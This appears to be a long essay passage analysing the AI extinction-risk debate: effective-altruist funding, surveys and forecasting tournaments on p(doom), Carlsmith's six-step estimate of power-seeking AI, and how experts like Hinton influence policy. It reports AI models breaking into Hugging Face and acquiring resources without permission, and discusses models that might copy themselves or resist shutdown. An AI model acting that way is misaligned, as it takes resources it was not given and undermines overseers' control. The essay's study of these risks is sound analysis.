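Business leaders began attacking effective altruism in public after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Two of the directors who voted to remove him had links to organisations connected with the movement. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, blamed the board members' "religion", and the heads of Cohere, Shopify and Coinbase joined in, Brownell reports. The attacks moved into government in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear in pursuit of regulatory capture, in which firms shape rules to serve themselves. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

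The campaign and the scholars rely on some of the same facts. Effective altruists did fund Anthropic, and a foundation did pay Senate fellows. But they propose different remedies. Cremer and Kemp want moratoriums to be among the options and the public to have more say, and Ahmed wants lawmakers to deal with harms they can already measure. Sacks and the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, want fewer restrictions on AI companies. If the field's members came out against all regulation, Sacks would presumably stop criticising them, but the scholars' criticism of how the field works would still apply.

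California's SB 1047 counts against the charge of regulatory capture. The bill would have exempted nearly every start-up, and the existential-risk organisations that backed it sold no AI models. The charge remains somewhat plausible against Anthropic, which gave the bill qualified support.

Industry also has plenty of money on the other side. At Metcalf's figure, the $25 million that Brockman planned to add to Leading the Future and then withheld would have paid for the congressional fellowships for two and a half years. Companies can also influence research more directly than a foundation can. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. These are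 former employees' accounts, but they describe a funder screening conclusions, which is more than Cremer alleged against Open Philanthropy.

### Changing minds or choosing them

Donors can influence a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 100 people study AI risk and 30 of them think a takeover by AI is the main danger. If a foundation then funds 70 more researchers who all already hold this view, the share who hold it rises from 30 percent to 59 percent, and a survey would show a new majority.

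Most of the known cases look like selection of this kind. L'Allié started reading about AI in 2015, seven years before his grants, and came to regard it as the great issue of his generation. MIRI's Yudkowsky was worried long before Open Philanthropy existed. The Future of Life Institute moved from asking for research to demanding a prohibition after it had stopped receiving Open Philanthropy's money, so that funding can't have caused the change. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, told Brownell that abundant funding probably affects whether junior researchers enter the field and what they work on. Influencing which questions researchers study can badly distort a field, but it is different from influencing their conclusions.

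The field's internal disagreements also suggest that donors don't dictate its conclusions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, many of whom thought that a takeover by misaligned AI was the main threat, though the interviewer met more opposition to this view than expected. A reader of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI*, a forum version of the report, noticed that the experts' complaints about their own field fell into two groups. Some wanted it to be less insular and less extreme, and not to campaign for a pause. Others wanted it to keep its distance from AI companies and do more about policy. However, the interviewer chose people who were already AI safety experts, so the interviews can't show which opinions may have kept others from becoming experts.

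Researchers could test whether grants change recipients' conclusions by comparing applicants a foundation narrowly funded with those it narrowly rejected. If the foundation scores proposals out of 100 and funds those above 70, applicants who scored 69 and 71 are nearly alike. If both groups held similar views when they applied, but the funded group later published markedly higher estimates of danger, the grants would be the most likely cause. The researchers would have to keep track of rejected applicants who left the field, or they would miss the people who stopped worrying about AI when they took other jobs.

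The collapse of FTX in November 2022 offers another test, because its Future Fund closed over a fraud unrelated to its grantees' results. If researchers who lost that money became less alarmed than similar researchers with other funders, or began to publish doubts they had kept to themselves, this would be strong evidence that the grants had influenced what they said. The most useful records for checking Cremer's complaint would be funders' notes on applicants who had criticised them, together with those applicants' later success. Open Philanthropy could have settled much of the argument in 2021 by letting an independent auditor examine those records, and Coefficient Giving could still do so.

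## What estimates of extinction risk are worth

Both sides of the dispute quote probabilities of extinction. Some are one person's judgement, like Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent, and others come from surveys and forecasting tournaments. The figures change easily as people repeat them. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reports that Hubinger was speaking of the next ten years, but the summary at the top of the article shortens this to "this decade".

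Even an accurately quoted figure can mislead. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression put the risk above 50 percent, but that he lowered it to between 10 and 20 percent after allowing for the views of people who disagreed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, lists him at about 50 percent, which reflects his impression before that adjustment.

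### One poll, two conclusions

In 2016 Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a group of leading researchers. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought anyone would achieve it. Of 193 fellows, 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, and 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years. Another 67.5 percent answered "more than 25 years", and 25 percent "never". Etzioni combined the last two groups and wrote in MIT Technology Review that 92.5 percent of the experts considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the article's headline, the experts did not think it a threat to humanity.

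Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered in the same magazine six weeks later. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A fellow who expected it in 30 years could still be very worried, and three quarters of the fellows expected it eventually. They preferred an earlier survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

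Etzioni and his opponents both reported the numbers accurately. They disagreed about whether a danger more than 25 years away counts as a danger. Etzioni assumed it doesn't, and no answer to his question could have shown whether he was right.

### What AI researchers answered

The 5 percent median that Bengio cites comes from a much larger survey. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Katja Grace leads the project at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Surveys like this are a form of expert elicitation, which gathers experts' judgements as numbers where nobody has direct data.

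The survey gave each participant one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The resulting paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports these answers:

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
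| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Losing control of AI, in the second row, is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet its median is twice as high. Perhaps researchers found the danger easier to believe once the question named a cause.

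Wording affected the researchers' forecasts of dates even more. Some participants named the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave the probability of this happening by particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups and got 2047. But when they asked about machines able to do every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116.

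None of the three questions was about extinction alone. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction, and that the share may be low, since some participants wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Headlines announcing a 5 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity were therefore wrong about the researchers' answers.

### The quarrel over the survey

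Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections soon after the results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that Etzioni had polled, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many were written from the "AI-doomer" point of view, partly because some required participants to assume that machines better than people at everything would one day exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that Grace had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruists.

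Grace defends the survey most fully in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, from October 2025. She argues that a 15 percent response rate is normal for a survey of this size, and that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people worried about extinction had no special reason to accept. She adds that about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. On funding, she replies that much of the money went on paying participants about $50 each to make the sample less biased, which would make little sense if she wanted a biased result.

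Her best evidence is that participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so alarmed volunteers cannot have produced that figure. But this strengthens Dietterich's complaint that most participants were unlikely to have carried out a careful risk analysis. The survey's own example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this". If people who have barely considered a question give much the same answer as people who have studied it, studying it probably has little effect on the answer.

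There is also some doubt about whether respondents who answer 5 percent mean it literally. In a separate experiment that Grace discusses, researchers first told people that the chance of dying from lightning was 1 in 300,000, then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than usual. Grace fairly replies that researchers have seen this effect only once and that the low answers may be no more reliable than the high ones, but this gives little reason to trust either.

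The survey is strong evidence that many AI researchers take the risk of catastrophe seriously. In a question that nearly all respondents answered, 58 percent of 2,704 researchers gave "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5 percent chance. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thinks the risk is zero, that is still nearly 1,600 published AI researchers. Noahpinion cited the survey to make this point in September 2026, when many people thought Coxon's warning was new and eccentric.

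Researchers' forecasts about their own field give another reason for caution. In 2023 they expected AI to take more than ten years to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, but it took less than three. Having underestimated AI's abilities, they might also have underestimated its danger. But forecasting what AI can do differs from forecasting how it will affect people, and forecasts of its effects have not yet been tested.

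### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results a year later, so people still quote the 2023 figures. The newer surveys are smaller, and several measure something else.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) wrote to 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. He found two clusters of opinion. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and others as an agent that would come to protect itself. People in the first group knew less about research on AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63 percent had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Bostrom's argument about power-seeking. Field infers that better explanation might change minds. It might, but people who think a danger is imaginary also have little reason to read about it,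 and we can't tell from a single survey whether their doubt comes from unfamiliarity or leads to it. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, where he was also a fellow.

The choice of respondents can affect an estimate more than the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a Harvard audience answered a question adapted from Grace's. Before the event, the median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend an event about extinction from AI are presumably more worried about it than most.

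Other surveys also counted harms less severe than extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts assembled by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 30 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, although nearly half of the sample expected AI's long-term effect to be good. These answers are compatible because a risk can be major without being likely.

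### Paying people to persuade each other

Surveys record first reactions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to find out what would happen if people had time to argue. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

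Rose Hadshar, who summarised the results with the institute, describes four stages over four months. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally compared their reasoning with another team's. The institute offered money for accuracy and for explanations that other people found persuasive. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so it also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

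The median forecasts for 2100 were far apart:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that discussion did not change minds among the specialists or the superforecasters. The specialists were not a random sample of their profession, and about half of them dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. That might explain why the groups started so far apart, but not why months of paid argument failed to bring them together.

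In 2025 the institute scored both groups' forecasts on the questions whose answers had become known. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, and specialists had given it 8.6 percent. AI won gold that summer, and both estimates had been much too low. Across all the short-range questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people who feared AI most were about as accurate as the rest.

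The institute also looked for the source of the disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 22 people, half worried and half sceptical, and asked them to find events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of 20.

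The Hugging Face break-in met part of that description, because the models acquired resources without permission, but they did not resist shutdown. The participants estimated that even a complete demonstration would have left most of the gap between the two groups in place. The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within a thousand years, so much of their dispute is about how soon such harm might come.

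### The forecasts of 2026

The institute now questions a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities that AI will cause a disaster that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Disaster by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
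|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. An overall estimate of extinction risk depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, and counts all other outcomes as slow progress, would estimate the risk at 3.6 percent by 2100. If they gave rapid progress a 60 percent chance, their estimate would be 6.8 percent.

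These are not forecasts of extinction, which the specialists in the 2022 tournament thought a quarter as likely as a disaster on this scale. If the same ratio holds for the new panel, its 10 percent would correspond to about 2.5 percent for extinction. The panel answered in May and June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face break-in, so its members may be more worried now.

The gap between the groups may be closing on another question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how important the panel expects AI to be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means as important as electricity. Among people who answered in mid-2025 and again nine months later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved without a tournament, apparently because both groups had watched AI improve.

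Even a careful institute can misdescribe its own numbers. One reported a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030, but it had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. These are different measures, because if every expert were sure that exactly 23 percent of the panel would say so, the chance of a majority saying so would be zero. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to a comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

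### The argument for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They consider three grounds for trusting a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no such reference class, because it has never happened and nothing else is much like it. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from tested laws of motion, but nobody has a tested theory of how AI would behave. That leaves personal judgement, which people can trust if the forecaster has a good record. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that treats AI's dangers as serious, also concedes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

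Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may not do well on rare disasters, and their forecasts of rare disasters are hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance and another gives each a 0.1 percent chance. If none happens, the second forecaster looks only slightly better, because the chance of that result was 37 percent by the first forecaster's estimates and 90 percent by the second's. Telling them apart with confidence would take forecasts of several hundred possible disasters. Extinction forecasts can't be tested this way, because extinction is a single event and nobody would survive it to check them.

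In Scripps News's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. Her criticism applies to the prediction that AI will probably kill everyone one day, which no observation before the event could disprove. It applies less to the claims behind that prediction, such as that models will resist shutdown or that AI can help an amateur make a virus, because researchers can test both.

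Grace replies that nobody can avoid guessing, because every AI policy depends on assumptions about the future. A government that declines to estimate a risk still acts as if it were large or small. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of extinction exceeds 1 percent, a government that rejects it is acting as though the probability were no higher than that.

This reply is right about decisions but proves less than it seems to. Rejecting the precaution shows at most that a government puts the risk below 1 percent, and its estimate might be 0.9 percent or one in a billion. A government might also reject the precaution because it doubts that it would work. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense over the whole range of estimates, which removes the need to choose one. However, they would still need to choose when judging a policy that makes sense in only part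 of the range, such as a long moratorium.

### Multiplying six steps

Another way to improve on a bare guess is to divide it into parts. Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which asks whether AI that seeks power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
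| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans strategically and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
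| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to 5.1 percent. Carlsmith soon raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, which suggests that the separate estimates only loosely constrain the total. Steps 3 and 5 are the most disputed, because they depend on how hard alignment is and whether people could stop a system that had gone wrong. Setting both to 80 percent gives a total of 20.6 percent, while setting both to 10 percent gives 0.3 percent. Changing these two estimates is therefore enough to cover nearly the whole gap between the worried and the sceptical groups in the institute's study.

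Yudkowsky objects that splitting an estimate into many steps makes the final probability too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to assign any step 98 percent, and six steps at a cautious 80 percent give only 26 percent, while six at 95 percent give 74. People also forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If safe systems really are much harder to build, for example, step 4 becomes more likely than it looks today. Yudkowsky's favourite example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver divided the path to the nomination into six stages, gave each about 50 percent and arrived at 2 percent.

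The objection is a good reason to check a product against a direct estimate, but it doesn't show how far to raise the result. A chain can also leave out other routes to the same end, which would make the total too low, or include a step that is in fact nearly impossible, which would make it too high. Pinker's point about vivid scenarios describes an error that makes estimates too high. Growiec and Prettner show how little the method constrains the estimate. They divide p(doom) into four parts and find values for the parts that reproduce the estimates of various well-known experts, but they decline to make a prediction of their own.

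Carlsmith's steps are still useful because they show where two people disagree. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent can go through the list, find that they disagree only about step 5, and investigate that step.

### Which premises divide people

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, made this kind of comparison on a large scale, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an American series of long interviews. They had language models break down what guests said about AI into premises, sort these into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, and fill in any that a speaker had left unstated. For extinction and similar risks, they then compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones to find where the reasoning first diverged.

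| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of the original disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

So two thirds of the disagreements were about what AI will do and why. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, agree that extinction would be terrible and mostly agree about present AI. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved systems could undo the damage from a bad one.

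The result matches the Forecasting Research Institute's finding from its 22 participants. But podcast guests are not a representative sample of any group, and the method works only on people willing to discuss extinction at length, whereas Whittaker's main complaint is that people discuss it too much. Values would probably matter more if the comparison included critics like her, or if it asked what people would give up to reduce the risk. Bostrom and Häggström agree about most of the dangers of AI but reached opposite conclusions about delay.

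### Decisions the numbers can bear

The estimates are good enough for decisions where the right choice is the same at either end of the range. The institute's sceptics put the risk at 0.12 percent, and its worried group put it at 20 percent. Both groups should support compulsory reporting of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in if it would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.01 percent, and both should oppose a drastic measure that would be worthwhile only above 30 percent. They would disagree about a policy that is worthwhile only above 1 percent, and another survey won't help because a legislature can find a respectable group of experts on either side.

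The estimates aren't precise enough for the comparisons people often make with them. A median of 5 percent for AI doesn't establish that it is a greater danger than engineered viruses at 3 percent, and a fall in an estimate from 10 percent to 8 doesn't establish that a policy has worked. A campaigner who quotes the mean of 16 percent and an opponent who quotes the superforecasters' 0.38 percent are both reporting real results, but each has chosen which result to quote.

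Changes in risk estimates over time deserve more trust than the estimates themselves, provided that the same people answer the same question. A participant who tends to say 5 percent for anything unlikely will presumably do so every year, so a move to 15 percent would be informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could track such changes for catastrophic risk. Its next answers will be the first since the models broke into Hugging Face. If both experts and superforecasters raise their estimates sharply, that will be better evidence of growing danger than any single p(doom).

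## How prominent scientists and philosophers influence AI policy

Legislators can't tell from the figures whether the risk of extinction is closer to 0.12 percent or 20 percent, so they have to decide whom to believe. In September 2026, many of them took up a 27-year-old researcher's warning that far better-known scientists had been giving for years. Scholars have studied what makes people influential and what makes them reliable, which are often different things.

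### Standing and an audience

The American judge Richard Posner, in *Public Intellectuals* (2001), described a public intellectual as someone who draws on learning to address a broad educated public on political questions. He thought the market for such people worked badly because professors whose televised forecasts fail keep their secure posts, and hardly anyone tracks their errors. Posner listed 546 public intellectuals and found little correlation between how often the press mentioned them and how often other scholars cited them.

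The historian Stefan Collini took a kinder view in *Absent Minds* (2006), where he describes being an intellectual as a role that a person comes to occupy. The role requires achievement in scholarship, science or art, access to a wider audience, something to say about that audience's general concerns, and a reputation for saying it well. On this view, speaking outside one's speciality is part of the role. Hinton and Pinker clearly fit the description. Coxon did not when he resigned, because hardly anyone outside the laboratories had heard of him. His contribution was closer to that of a witness, and its value depended on what he had seen.

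### Tests for an outsider

In a 2001 paper, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested five kinds of evidence:

- how well each expert argues and answers the other;
- how many other experts agree;
- how people who assess experts rate them, for example through degrees and prizes;
- their interests and biases;
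- their past record.

Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they judged independently. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is serious, and that each expert is twice as likely to raise the alarm if it is serious as if it is not. Three independent alarms should raise your estimate to 47 percent. If two of the experts would have repeated whatever the third said, the three alarms should raise it only to 18 percent.

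Three Anthropic researchers, Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon in public, but they share an employer and a culture. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that people at the leading laboratories work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. If Lambert is right, the three researchers' agreement is weak evidence about extinction, though still good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe.

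The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish "contributory" expertise, the ability to do a specialist's work, from "interactional" expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. Collins spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a 2006 test, most of the physicists who compared his written answers with a real specialist's could not tell which were his. An outsider can therefore earn serious attention, but only through long contact with the people who do the work.

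In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls experts trespassers when they pass judgement in a field where they lack competence, as the chemist Linus Pauling did when he promoted vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne adds that some questions belong to several fields at once. Extinction from AI is one such question. It involves machine learning, computer security, biology, war and politics, so everyone who states a probability for it, known as a p(doom), is trespassing in at least one of these fields.

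### Five speakers

Here are the same tests applied to four well-known participants in the dispute and one laboratory employee.

| Speaker | Expertise | Questions beyond it | Record | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Neural networks | Consciousness, jobs, how a takeover would unfold | Backed neural networks when few did; wrong about radiologists | Left Google before campaigning |
| Pinker | Language and the human mind | Building and securing AI systems | Underestimated language models | Books that defend optimism about progress |
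| Marcus | Cognitive science; how well systems generalise | War, investors' behaviour | Underestimated some abilities; right that errors would persist | Books and a newsletter built on scepticism |
| Bender | Linguistics and language technology | What future systems will do, how legislatures spend their time | Few forecasts that anyone can score | A book and a podcast critical of AI |
| Coxon | Training language models; what his colleagues say | Biology, war, politics | None yet | Gave up shares by leaving |

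Hinton's Nobel Prize is excellent evidence that he understands how neural networks learn, but it is no evidence for his views on consciousness. Prospect reports that very few cognitive scientists share his suspicion that today's AI is aware. Pinker's knowledge of the mind is directly relevant to whether intelligent systems would also be ambitious, but not to whether a company's computer network is secure.

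In the essay *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute claims that artificial general intelligence already exists. They argue that high benchmark scores, and even solutions to open mathematical problems, don't establish flexible intelligence. Marcus is writing within his expertise there, but he goes outside it when he explains how investors respond to warnings. He also complains that people who predict extinction know nothing about how war works, though he is not a military specialist either.

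Bender told TIME that she is a linguist and not an AI researcher. This undersells her, since her *Curriculum Vitae* lists more than 20 years as head of a computational linguistics laboratory and an adjunct post in computer science. She also told TIME that nobody can expect a system to learn what is not in its training data. AI has since proved theorems that no training text contained, so her remark needs a narrower reading, perhaps that models can't learn unrecorded facts about the world.

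Coxon can report what people at two companies say to one another. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared what the pressure to win would lead to. His charge that neither company was acting responsibly is therefore partly a judgement about the race rather than a report of misconduct he had witnessed. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) adds that he left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had no stake in Anthropic's valuation.

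### Philosophers and the words of policy

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, with recommendations from Musk and Bill Gates, and governments soon began discussing its subject. A White House report of October 2016 discussed superintelligent machines but concluded that long-term worries about them should have little effect on current policy. In its 2021 National AI Strategy, the British government promised to take the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI seriously. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union listed problems of "alignment with human intent" among the risks of AI. By September 2026 two members of Congress had put "superintelligence" in the title of a bill.

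Bostrom's terms spread more easily than his argument. In 2016, officials discussed his subject but rejected his priorities. Yudkowsky, Russell and others had also spread these ideas, so nobody can say how much of the change is due to Bostrom's book.

Other philosophers warned of different dangers. In an essay for The Atlantic in May 2023, Daniel Dennett compared AI that passes for a person with counterfeit money, because both destroy trust that society depends on. He wanted severe penalties for people who make or spread such AI. He also signed the Statement on AI Risk that month, so he evidently saw no need to choose between the two concerns. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, a rule Dennett would have welcomed, but the European Commission had proposed it two years before his essay.

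Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who once worked at Google, argues in *The AI Mirror* (2024) that AI systems reflect humanity's recorded past. She warns that people who mistake the reflection for a mind may come to see themselves as faulty machines and look for better machines. The danger she describes is a loss of confidence in human judgement, which no safety test of a model would detect.

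Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence. In his view, AI systems act effectively but understand nothing, so the people who build and use them remain responsible. In 2018 he chaired the scientific committee of AI4People, a European forum that proposed five ethical principles for AI. He also sat on the European Commission's expert group, whose 2019 guidelines contain similar principles, and the preamble of the AI Act refers to those guidelines. Floridi is far less widely known than Bostrom, but his influence on legislation is easier to trace, and serving on a drafting committee may shape policy more than writing a bestseller does.

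### Hinton's warning

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His departure gave journalists a simple story about an inventor alarmed by his own invention, and they have asked for his opinion ever since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that ChatGPT was then only months old and there was no public backlash against AI, so Hinton's warning had to persuade people on its merits.

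On 16 September 2026, Hinton briefed members of Congress at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The briefing was closed, with no oath and no transcript, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026), although people often call it testimony. The public knows only what the participants told reporters afterwards.

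Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He based this on AI's growing ability to design better AI. He is well qualified to judge that ability, but a deadline for legislation also depends on how fast companies, chip factories and governments move.

The briefing mostly reached people who were already sympathetic. SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) reports that Sanders invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came. Kennedy said that even a 1 percent chance of AI endangering humanity should be taken seriously. He evidently accepted the argument that a small probability is enough, which didn't require him to believe Hinton's own figure.

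### Signing together

A collective statement can show that many experts share a view, and it can make that view safe to express. The Center for AI Safety wanted its 2023 statement to make it easier to speak up about extreme risks, which it thought people still found hard to do. An official who worries in private can see from a list of eminent signatories that saying so won't end a career, even if the list contains no new evidence.

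Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement came out. He later shared the statement, writing that his government was looking at it "very carefully", and hosted the AI Safety Summit that November. The signatures may have strengthened an interest he already had.

The Future of Life Institute chose a wider range of signatories for its October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, including Prince Harry, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, as well as Hinton and Bengio. By Goldman's tests, Prince Harry's signature is not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, but it shows politicians that they can support a ban without joining a faction.

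Sanders published an article about existential dangers from AI that December, which Bender's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, criticised as "doomer gloom". The following September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. This timing is consistent with the campaign having influenced Sanders, though he may have reached the same view independently. The bill is much harsher than the institute's call. Violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

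On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon's resignation, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The paper is about AI companies' conduct in mathematics, not extinction, despite its date and title. The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because mathematicians want understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it. According to Talking Points Memo, one of the medallists, Terence Tao, had also told The Atlantic that AI was closing down collaboration and the sharing of information in mathematics.

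The medallists were better placed than most people who make statements about AI, because they were describing harm to their own discipline. Their expertise gave them a strong case, but they had no means of making a company listen. The practice continued, and OpenAI released its large collection of solutions the following month.

### The Coxon episode

Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September, in a seven-post thread. He wrote that the developers of AI sincerely fear it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first.

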